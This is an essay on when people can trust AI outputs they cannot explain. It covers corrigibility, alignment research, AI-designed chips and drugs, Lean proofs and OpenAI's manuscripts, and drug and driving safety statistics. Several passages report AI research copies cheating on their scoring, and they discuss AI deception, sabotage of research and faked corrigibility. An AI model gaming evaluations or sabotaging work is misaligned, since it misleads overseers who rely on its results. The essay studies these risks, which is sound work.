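Harms imagines an AI system called Yunna, equivalent to a thousand very clever people working together. Its developers have trained it to be corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down, but errors in their training examples have left it with a slightly wrong idea of corrigibility. They can read its reasoning, examine its internal workings and set traps to see whether it misbehaves. He asks whether they could get from this to a fully corrigible system.

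He goes through Wentworth's difficulties and groups them into three dangers. He puts the chance that a sudden jump in ability would bring doom at 25%, deception at 50%, and confusion about what corrigibility really means at 70%. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is

$$0.75\times 0.5\times 0.3\approx 0.11.$$

Harms offers the numbers as thinking aloud, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the dangers are independent. The chance of success could be as high as 30% if the dangers tended to occur together, or zero if they tended to occur separately. Even a 30% chance of success would be a terrible risk to take with everyone's life, so the estimate gives little support for going ahead, though it does count against treating failure as certain.

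Wentworth objected in the comments that developers who reward Yunna for answers that look corrigible are selecting for the appearance of corrigibility. He argued that it might well be easier for a system to produce a convincing report of searching its own mind for problems than to do the search. Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A teacher can't see understanding directly, but if a student passes harder and harder tests with nobody around to give hints, the teacher eventually has good reason to think the student understands.

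Wentworth replied that people who measure something easy in order to learn about something hard usually misunderstand how the two are connected. He said other fields avoid this where enough customers can recognise a faulty product. The disagreement is partly over whether Yunna's developers can check against any outcome as hard to mistake as a death.

### Which research people can check

AI companies hope to have AI systems do much of alignment research. Researchers would then build more powerful systems using results they might not be able to follow. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) ranks research by how easily people can judge it.

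Work that improves a measured score is the easiest to accept without understanding it. Researchers can measure whether a new training method makes a model faster without knowing why it does. Much of the research that makes AI systems more capable is like this.

Ordinary empirical science is harder to judge, but people have a good record of judging it by asking whether a hypothesis fits the data and whether its new predictions come true. Carlsmith puts mathematics in the same group, because mathematicians have reliable ways to check a proof. He thinks a lot of alignment research belongs there too, such as experiments on how AI systems behave in situations they were not trained on.

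Conceptual research is the hardest, because people can't test it by experiment or proof and have to judge it by thinking about it. His examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political arguments. Progress in these fields has been less clear, and people rarely come to agree. Some of the most important questions in alignment are of this kind.

The ranking depends on how people can check an idea, and difficult ideas can be easy to check. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but astronomers could test its predictions, so it counts as empirical science.

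Carlsmith proposes using AI systems first to do very large amounts of empirical research, much of it aimed at finding better ways to judge other kinds of research. For example, people could use other AI systems to help them find errors in an argument. He is unsure how far this can go, and doubts that it would let people with no training in physics judge new work in string theory. People could also judge the process that produced a piece of research, by testing how well an AI system does on problems with known answers and asking whether it will do as well where nobody can check.

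The plan depends on the AI systems not sabotaging the research or holding back their best work. Carlsmith also worries that research to make AI more capable may be easier to automate than safety research, so that companies build dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* addresses the same worry and argues that safety research is not drastically different from research in other fields, but grants that nobody can safely test a safety technique on a superintelligence.

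People can't judge how much damage a piece of work could do by how easy it is to check. The fusion generator would belong in the easiest group, since anyone can measure how much power it produces. A bad philosophical argument is much harder to judge, but it does no harm if nobody acts on it.

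## AI designs and results already accepted without being understood

Engineers, drug developers and mathematicians have already accepted some AI outputs that they can't explain, after testing them, and held back on others. The tests ranged from laboratory bench measurements to randomised trials. They also included machine-checked proofs, which give more assurance than any trial could.

### Wireless chips

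A wireless chip contains small metal patterns that carry, split and filter radio signals. Engineers usually start from a shape whose behaviour they already understand and adjust its dimensions until it does what they want. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* describes this process as slow and dependent on trial and error or the designer's experience. Wilkins writes in *AI Designed an Alien Chip That Works, But Experts Can’t Explain Why* that it typically takes days to weeks.

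Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, worked in the opposite direction. They specified the behaviour they wanted, and a deep-learning system produced a matching metal pattern in minutes. Engineers specify such behaviour with numbers called scattering parameters. If a structure has several ports where signals can enter and leave, then

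$$b_i=\sum_j S_{ij}\,a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the wave entering at port $j$, $b_i$ is the wave leaving at port $i$, and $S_{ij}$ gives how much of the first comes out as the second, and with what delay.

The resulting patterns look random. "Humans cannot really understand them," said Kaushik Sengupta, the Princeton engineer who led the work. Wilkins reports that the patterns outperformed human-designed structures in tests.

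Sengupta's remark is easy to take too far, because engineers can calculate how any pattern will behave, even a random-looking one, using equations for radio waves in metal that physicists have known since the nineteenth century. But they can't explain a random-looking pattern part by part, as they could a familiar shape, by pointing to the piece that blocks an unwanted frequency. Lithium is understood even less, since nobody can calculate what it will do to a manic patient.

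The test is also unusually complete. A passive metal structure's response to two signals at once is the sum of its responses to each, so engineers need only 16 measured numbers at each frequency to calculate how a four-port structure will respond to any combination of signals at that frequency. A drug trial can't be this complete, because the next patient may differ from everyone in it.

The measurements don't cover untested frequencies, changes as the chip heats up or ages, or interference from parts placed too close by. They also don't apply to the next design. The same system produced faulty designs, which Sengupta says people still have to correct, so engineers have to check each new pattern.

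### Gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are ripples in space from events such as the collision of two black holes. Detectors find them by sending laser light down two arms several kilometres long and comparing how far the light has travelled. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes using software to search a huge number of arrangements of lasers and mirrors for those with the least noise. It presents more than 50 designs that beat the plans for the next generation of detectors.

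All of these designs exist only in simulation. The simulator uses well-established physics, but it may leave out some of the problems of a real detector, such as stray light, slightly distorted mirrors and the difficulty of holding dozens of parts steady at once.

Searching for the best score makes such errors matter more. If 10,000 designs were equally good and the simulator's scores had independent errors, typically of 5%, the design with the highest score would look about 19% better than it was. Real simulator errors aren't independent, but a search will still tend to favour designs whose scores are too high.

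Physicists can't afford to build 50 detectors to see which ones work, though they can test parts of a design on a laboratory bench. Krenn and colleagues worked out how some of the stranger designs function. Knowing how a design functions is more useful for a detector than for a chip, because a physicist who knows why it should work can ask whether it depends on something the simulator got wrong.

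### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs and often kills. Insilico Medicine, a drug company, used AI twice in looking for a treatment, first to choose a target. According to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs*, a review of AI in drug discovery, the company's software learned from patients' lung data and from text such as scientific papers and trial results. Researchers then filtered the candidates for proteins that a small, patentable molecule could act on, and chose an enzyme called TNIK.

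A second AI system then generated molecules to block the enzyme, TNIK. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that the system designed them to bond with a particular spot on TNIK and added a water-repelling part to fill a deep pocket nearby. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to naming the candidate drug that became rentosertib.

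Scientists have a clear account of how rentosertib works, though people sometimes cite it as a drug nobody understands because an AI system designed it. It blocks TNIK, a protein that passes on several signals that make cells called fibroblasts produce scar tissue. It may be hard to retrace exactly why the software favoured TNIK over thousands of other proteins, but that is a question about how the drug was found. Rentosertib differs from lithium in having a good theory behind it but, so far, only limited evidence that it helps.

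After a first trial in 78 healthy people, investigators in China tested the drug for 12 weeks on 71 adults with the disease in a phase 2a trial, an early test in patients that mainly assesses safety. They randomly assigned patients to a placebo or one of three regimens (30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day or 60 milligrams once a day), and everyone continued their usual treatment. *A Scoping Review* describes the drug as safe and tolerable, with rare problems that included liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

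The investigators also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which normally falls as the disease progresses. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres in the 60-milligram group and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

The gap of about 119 millilitres is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people. If the change in lung capacity over 12 weeks typically varies by about 190 millilitres between patients, a useless dose would beat the placebo by at least this much about 3% of the time. The trial tested three doses, so if all three were useless, the chance that at least one would do this could be as high as 9%. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether patients live longer or whether the drug slowly harms the liver.

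*The Shared Pathological Niche*, published in October 2026, still discusses what the drug could mean "if its efficacy is confirmed". Investigators have planned another phase 2a trial in 60 adults in the United States. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* treats the drug's progress as validating the use of AI to choose targets and improve molecules. That seems premature, because many drugs with good theories behind them fail after reaching this stage.

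### Proofs that a machine checks

A trial can only cover a sample of cases, so even a large one can miss a rare failure.

In mathematics, a long run of successes can be misleading. The formula $n^2+n+41$ gives a prime number for every $n$ from 0 to 39, but at $n=40$ it gives $41^2$, which isn't prime.

Mathematicians avoid this problem by proving that something is true in every case. For example, the first $n$ odd numbers always add up to $n^2$. This is clearly true when $n$ is 1. If it is true for some $n$, then adding the next odd number, $2n+1$, gives

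$$n^2+2n+1=(n+1)^2,$$

so it is true for the next number as well, and therefore for all of them.

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof so precisely that a computer can check it. A fairly small program, called the kernel, rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. An AI system could write a proof a million lines long that no human ever reads, and the kernel would check it just as strictly as a short one.

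People still have to trust that the kernel has no serious bugs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) lists two other requirements. The proof must not bring in extra assumptions or shortcuts, and the formal statement must mean what people think it means. Software can look for extra assumptions, but someone has to read the statement. For example, any claim about all even prime numbers greater than 2 is true because there are no such numbers, so Lean would accept a proof of it.

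Mathematicians therefore have much better grounds for accepting a proof they don't understand than doctors had for accepting lithium. They need to understand only the theorem and the definitions it uses, which may run to a few pages. However, they don't learn why the theorem is true.

A paper accompanying a Lean proof may not explain why the theorem is true, because Lean can accept the formal proof even when the paper's argument is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least $-1$. The theorem is true, but the proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it.

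The same thing seems to have happened with a far harder problem. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down after a smooth start. The company published a paper and a Lean proof, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the two don't match. For example, one estimate in the paper relies on four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding step in Lean needs five. Another estimate differs in both form and argument.

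They make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, mathematicians have good reason to believe the theorem but still have to check the paper meant to explain it. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, has said only that it has "apparently" been solved.

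Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical writing faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result covers all possible texts, including hopelessly ambiguous ones, so it doesn't stop a mathematician from checking that a particular theorem means what it should.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published some of its 2026 mathematical results with strong checks. When one of its models disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof for each of the ten results.

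On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and many of them had neither kind of check. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%. Readers can rely on Lean for these, provided that somebody has checked the formal statements. For the rest, they have only the written argument, and OpenAI warned that some of these might have problems.

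OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Accounts differ on who found the mistake. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's claim that it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

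Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, whom Infobae quotes, thinks that most of the results will turn out to be right or fixable, but that some proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would help readers judge the unchecked results. Suppose the model correctly solved 335 of the 4,000 problems and produced a convincing but wrong proof for one in a hundred of the others. About 37 of the 372 problems in the release, or one in ten, would then have wrong proofs. Nobody can tell whether the true share of wrong proofs is one in ten or one in a thousand without knowing how often the model fails and how often it fails convincingly. Drug regulators have the same trouble when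 a company publishes only its successful trials.

By the end of November, outside mathematicians had responded mainly with corrections and complaints. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says in Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse* that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and couldn't understand it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop, though another mathematician thought the ones he read were better than usual at citing other people's work. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted said its involvement didn't validate the results.

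OpenAI handled its next release more carefully. It says it has disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. Hundreds of papers rely on that limit, so a mistake would matter much more than one in an isolated theorem. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI published the model's output and asked a group of experts, including the scientists who first proposed the hypothesis, to examine and explain it. It has left another result, a 1,147-page proof in theoretical physics, with a committee of five physicists, who won't release it until they are convinced it's correct.

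### Research methods found by AI

AI companies also test opaque research methods by measuring their results. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, the company gave nine copies of its model Claude a problem in alignment research. People may one day have to train AI systems that are cleverer than they are. To imitate this, researchers use a weak AI model to teach a stronger one and see whether the student ends up better than its teacher. They score each teaching method by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

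$$\text{PGR}=\frac{A_{\text{student}}-A_{\text{teacher}}}{A_{\text{best}}-A_{\text{teacher}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{teacher}}$ is the weak model's performance, $A_{\text{student}}$ is the strong model's performance after learning from the weak model, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the strong model's performance after training on the correct answers. If the teacher got 60% of questions right and the best possible student got 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean the student got about 65% right, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean it got about 79%.

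Two human researchers spent seven days improving the most promising existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies of Claude, which could run experiments and share results with each other, reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the AI system, because its copies worked 800 hours in total and the two people presumably worked far fewer, though the copies' work was cheap at $22 an hour.

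Anthropic then checked whether the methods worked elsewhere, the equivalent of a new trial in different patients. The original score came from chat tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, still about twice the human score. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks this may be because it tested only one idea with a simple scoring method. It also says the AI researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given, so their methods may not work elsewhere.

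Some of the copies cheated. On one set of mathematics problems, the most common answer was usually the right one, so one copy ignored the weak teacher and told the student always to pick that answer. On a coding task, another copy ran the code against some tests and read off the answers. Both tricks scored well without helping to solve the problem of training a cleverer system. Anthropic's staff could spot the cheating because they could read what the copies had done, and they disqualified these entries. Anthropic now recommends that people inspect the methods as well as the scores.

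In August 2026, Anthropic extended the work to ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy. Claude looked for ways to train each one out of a small model and measured progress on public tests. Anthropic then checked the best methods on tests that Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they still worked. Anthropic rejected any method that made the model worse at certain other tasks, much as drug investigators look for side effects. The methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour.

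On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, and six experienced human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favored Claude, because the people had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their methods after seeing the results, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. The best methods were also closer than the averages, with Claude's only 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic sees the study more as evidence that Claude can find promising methods for people to refine than as a contest.

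Anthropic also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This test is much more realistic than one on small models, but Anthropic hasn't tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

Anthropic then had Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 records of the AI researchers' work, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. The true number could be higher, since the count includes only attempts the model recognised. Anthropic also notes that some kinds of bad behaviour are too rare or too new to have a test, and that a method might have damaged an ability nobody measured.

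### Alien science

Anthropic can still understand what its AI researchers did and why, but it worries that AI systems could one day produce what it calls an "alien science", with ideas that are very hard for people to verify and errors that are hard to notice.

The August study showed little sign of this. Most of the methods improved on ideas from published papers. Of the methods Claude proposed to reduce flattery, 98% used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-flattering answers. Methods like these are new in their details, but researchers in the field would recognise them.

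In *The Legibility Problem*, the biologist Carter expects AI science to become much stranger. He compares it with chess, where people trust the best programs but often can't explain their moves. He also points out that millions of people take the diabetes drug metformin, though its mechanism still isn't fully understood. But he thinks it matters that people found the drug through a long series of human experiments that began with herbal medicine. An AI-designed molecule could have no such history.

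Carter's objection matters most before a trial begins. A long history of human use gives doctors some idea of what a substance will do, but investigators have to get that information about a new molecule from animal tests and phase 1. Once a drug has passed large trials, its origin matters much less.

He also argues that people can't use a discovery they can't interpret. This is too strong, since engineers can use a chip whose pattern they can't explain, and mathematicians can rely on a theorem whose Lean proof they haven't read. In both cases, though, people understand exactly what they are getting, because they have the chip's measurements or the theorem's statement. Carter's warning fits the October manuscripts better, because a correct proof is of little use if nobody can read it and nobody has put it into Lean.

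### What made the tests possible

People accepted these opaque solutions where they could run a cheap test many times, knew in advance what would count as success, and could tolerate failure. A bad chip design wastes some silicon, and a bad training method wastes a few hours at $22 an hour. A Lean proof with a mistake doesn't pass. The patients who took rentosertib faced more serious risks, but the trial had only 71 people, and doctors could stop the drug if it harmed them.

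Where one of these conditions was missing, people have mostly waited. Physicists haven't built any of the simulated detectors, the physics committee is holding back its proof, and doctors can't prescribe rentosertib until larger trials show that it works. The main exception was OpenAI, which published its unformalised manuscripts before anyone had fully checked them and had to withdraw three within a day.

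These cases also come from fields where success is easy to measure, partly because researchers chose them for that reason. Anthropic says it deliberately picked an unusually suitable problem, with a single objective score, and that most alignment problems are messier. An AI system may already have given a government good advice about its economy, but nobody could show this as clearly as Anthropic could show a score of 0.97. A Lean proof wouldn't help much either, because it establishes only what follows from its definitions, and a real economy may not match them.

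## What a trial says about cases it did not include

Doctors use the results of a drug trial to treat patients who were not in it. There may be a thousand times as many of these patients as trial participants, they may take the drug for decades when the trial lasted a year, or they may live in a country where nobody ran a trial. Deaton and Cartwright argue that people can't apply a result to such patients without knowing why the treatment worked. A bigger or longer trial, or one in the new country, can sometimes make that knowledge unnecessary, but the trial needed may be impossibly large or long.

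### Harms too rare for the trial

Suppose investigators give a drug to $n$ patients and none of them suffers a particular harm. The risk may still be above zero. If the harm strikes each patient independently with probability $r$, the chance of seeing no cases is $(1-r)^n$. To find the largest risk that fits the result reasonably well, statisticians look for the value of $r$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

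$$(1-r)^n=0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-r)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. When $r$ is small, $\ln(1-r)$ is very close to $-r$, so

$$r\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If an adverse event hasn't occurred in $n$ cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for $n$ above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death, for example, can't exclude a death rate of 5%.

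If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, the risk of that harm could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If ten million people later take the drug, a harm at that rate would affect 10,000 of them. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 patients with no cases, and ruling out a risk above 1 in a million takes about 3 million. Even very large phase 3 trials usually enrol only tens of thousands.

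The rule gives an upper limit, and the real risk is often far below it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people who treat the limit as an estimate, out of caution, may make worse decisions, and that they should also use whatever else they know about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several limits exaggerates the risk further. Suppose investigators watched for ten harms in 3,000 patients and saw none. Adding up ten limits of 1 in 1,000 gives a total risk of up to 1 in 100. But since no patient suffered any of the ten, the investigators can apply the rule once to all ten together, and the limit is still 1 in 1,000.

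The rule applies only when the cases are independent. A program that reads the same scan correctly 3,000 times has passed one test, and 3,000 scans from one hospital may not be much better if the program makes its mistakes on images from other hospitals' scanners.

It also works only for harms that are rare without the drug. One case of an otherwise very rare liver failure is enough to raise suspicion, but if a drug causes heart attacks, investigators have to notice that there are more of them than usual. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack during the trial anyway and the drug raises this to 1.1%. That is also one extra case per 1,000 patients, but a trial needs about 160,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual standard of significance.

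### Miles without a death

A driverless car is an AI model in repeated use, and fatal crashes are rare even among human drivers. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, excluding a death rate that high takes

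$$\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

That is the easiest case. Showing that the cars' death rate is no worse than a human driver's doesn't show that they are better, and real cars will eventually kill somebody. If their true death rate were 20% below the human one, developers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the improvement, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Less serious outcomes are far easier to study because they happen more often. Cars that drove 3.9 million miles without injuring anyone would have shown an injury rate no worse than the human one. Kalra and Paddock found that test driving becomes less informative about deaths as cars get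 safer, and concluded that developers could not finish the necessary driving before putting the cars on sale.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven nearly that far, mostly by carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have killed about three people over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would only just rule out that rate. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American rate has moved between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014 and was 1.34 in 2022. At the 2022 rate, about 224 million miles without a death would be enough.

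Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, which gives it more events to count. Its cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58. The low count could be luck, but even its 95% upper limit, about nine crashes, would be a reduction of about 85%. This is strong evidence about serious crashes but weaker evidence about deaths alone.

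Waymo's results for single cities show that a record without crashes is weaker evidence when it covers fewer miles. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes involving death or serious injury than human drivers, since it had none in 8.6 million miles. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.35 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers there have 0.22, so Waymo's cars could be no safer than human drivers and still have had no such crash. The evidence from Atlanta is much stronger for crashes causing injuries of any severity. Waymo had about 7 of these, where human drivers would have had about 56.

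These miles also came from particular roads. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million earlier driverless miles and counts crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers overall, 76% fewer in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, on a small sample. A developer could not predict the figure for Chicago in January by averaging these. That would require knowing how snow affects the car's sensors and grip, or driving it there with a person ready to take over.

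A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among specialists in system safety, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat the car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so a more realistic calculation asks how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. But the contributor still finds strong claims hard to prove, because the result depends heavily on how confident people were to begin with. Waymo similarly decides whether a version is safe enough to release with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and uses the crash record afterwards to check that its process works.

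### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this difficulty long before driverless cars. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) looked at the standard for airliners, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

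They asked what people can conclude from testing a program for $t_0$ hours without a failure. If they knew nothing about the program beforehand, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has about a 99% chance of getting through a ten-hour flight, and no airline would accept a 1% risk of failure. It has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

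Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A company testing a single machine will almost certainly miss such a fault, but if 5,000 customers run the program all year, one of them will probably encounter it.

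Mechanical engineers can avoid some of this arithmetic because they understand how their products fail. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, so engineers can test it under more weight than it will ever carry and conclude that it is safe under less. Doctors rely on something similar when they raise a dose slowly and watch for the first signs of poisoning, as they learned to do with lithium. Software has no equivalent of weight or dose. A program can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next because of an unusual combination of ordinary values. Trained AI models share this weakness, since a tiny change to a picture can make a model name the wrong object.

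Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that other sources of confidence, such as a good record with similar products, help only a little. A team that will test for only a thousand hours but wants to claim an average of a million hours between failures essentially has to believe the claim before it starts testing. The American Bell system's telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until January 1990, when they had a large outage.

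The guidelines for certifying software in airliners set no numerical limit on its errors, because nobody could show that a program met one. They ask for good engineering practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini consider this a weaker form of assurance and prefer to design systems that don't need such reliable software. British nuclear regulators, for example, would not assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 times it is needed, so a plant has to have other safeguards. By the rule of three, engineers can test a claim of 1 in 10,000 with about 30,000 simulated emergencies. A hospital could likewise assume that an opaque AI model is only as reliable as a trial can demonstrate.

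### Harms that came later

Larger trials would not have caught the damage done by diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen. In the 1940s American doctors began giving it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, which they believed was caused by a shortage of hormones. In 1953 doctors at the University of Chicago published a blinded trial in which about 840 women took DES and about 800 took a placebo. The drug did not prevent miscarriages, but many doctors kept prescribing it.

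In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston reported eight young women with a vaginal cancer that doctors had almost never seen at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them, compared with none of the mothers of 32 similar young women without the cancer. That year the FDA advised doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women. Later studies put the risk of this cancer at about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters and found other harms that were much more common. By age 45, about 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility, compared with about 16% of unexposed women. Among those who had been pregnant, about 53% of exposed daughters had given birth early at least once, compared with about 18% of unexposed women.

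The Chicago investigators measured the outcomes of the pregnancies, so their trial could not have found any of this. A longer trial could have found some of it. Roughly 400 daughters were born to the women who took DES in Chicago. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that even one of them would develop the cancer was about a third. But if anyone had followed the daughters for thirty years, a doubling of infertility would have shown up clearly in a group of that size. Researchers did trace the Chicago children in the 1970s and found abnormalities in the daughters' reproductive organs.

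Nobody would have held back DES for thirty years to see how the patients' daughters fared, but people could have suspected a risk to them without waiting. Experiments on rats before the war had shown that oestrogens given in pregnancy could disturb the sexual development of the offspring. Anyone who took those results seriously would have had a reason to examine the daughters or refuse the drug. They needed to know only that DES could reach the fetus and act there, not how it was supposed to prevent miscarriage, and the theory about that was mistaken anyway.

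The Chicago trial did correctly show that the drug didn't work. If doctors had acted on this result in 1953, they would have spared nearly two decades of daughters from the drug's harm, because women have no reason to accept an unknown risk from a drug with no benefit.

### Harms that were there to be counted

The harm from rofecoxib came to light sooner and was more ordinary. Merck sold the drug as Vioxx, a painkiller easier on the stomach than older ones, after the FDA approved it in May 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, published in 2000, patients on rofecoxib had about half as many serious stomach and gut problems as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. They also had 20 heart attacks, compared with 4 in the naproxen group.

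Merck explained the result by arguing that naproxen protects the heart, as aspirin does, and that rofecoxib was harmless. The mechanism was plausible because naproxen and aspirin both make the blood less likely to clot. But naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, while aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. The trial could not show whether Merck was right because it had no placebo group.

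A Merck trial of whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel also showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 2,600 people took either rofecoxib or a placebo for up to three years. There were 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The yearly rates were 1.5 and 0.78 per 100 patients, or about one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. Merck withdrew it at the end of September 2004, five years and four months after approval. By then more than 80 million people had taken it.

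As with the heart drugs in CAST, doctors could hardly have noticed the harm DES did by watching their own patients. It came to light partly because the cancer DES caused was so rare in young women that eight cases stood out.

Rofecoxib is a difficult case for both sides of the argument. The pharmacologist Garret FitzGerald warned in 1999 that drugs of this type suppress a substance that keeps blood vessels open while sparing another that promotes clots, so people who understood the mechanism had a reason to count heart attacks from the start. But a different mechanism gave Merck a reason to dismiss the heart attacks it had counted, and a placebo group showed which explanation to believe. There was no such group for leaded petrol, whose harm was slow and reached nearly everyone.

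### The same programme in another country

A result can also fail to carry over because the new place is different. Cartwright's best-known example is the Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project, which the World Bank helped fund in southern India from 1980. Workers taught mothers how to feed young children and gave extra food to children who were not growing properly, and malnutrition fell. The evidence came from comparing places with and without the project, not from a randomised trial, but it persuaded people to copy the programme. Bangladesh began a similar one in 1995, and evaluators found little improvement in children's nutrition.

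Later research suggested why. The programme assumed that a mother who learned more about nutrition would feed her child better. But in rural Bangladesh, men usually did the shopping, and in many households the mother-in-law decided how to share out the food. Some of the extra food also went to other family members or replaced meals the child would otherwise have had.

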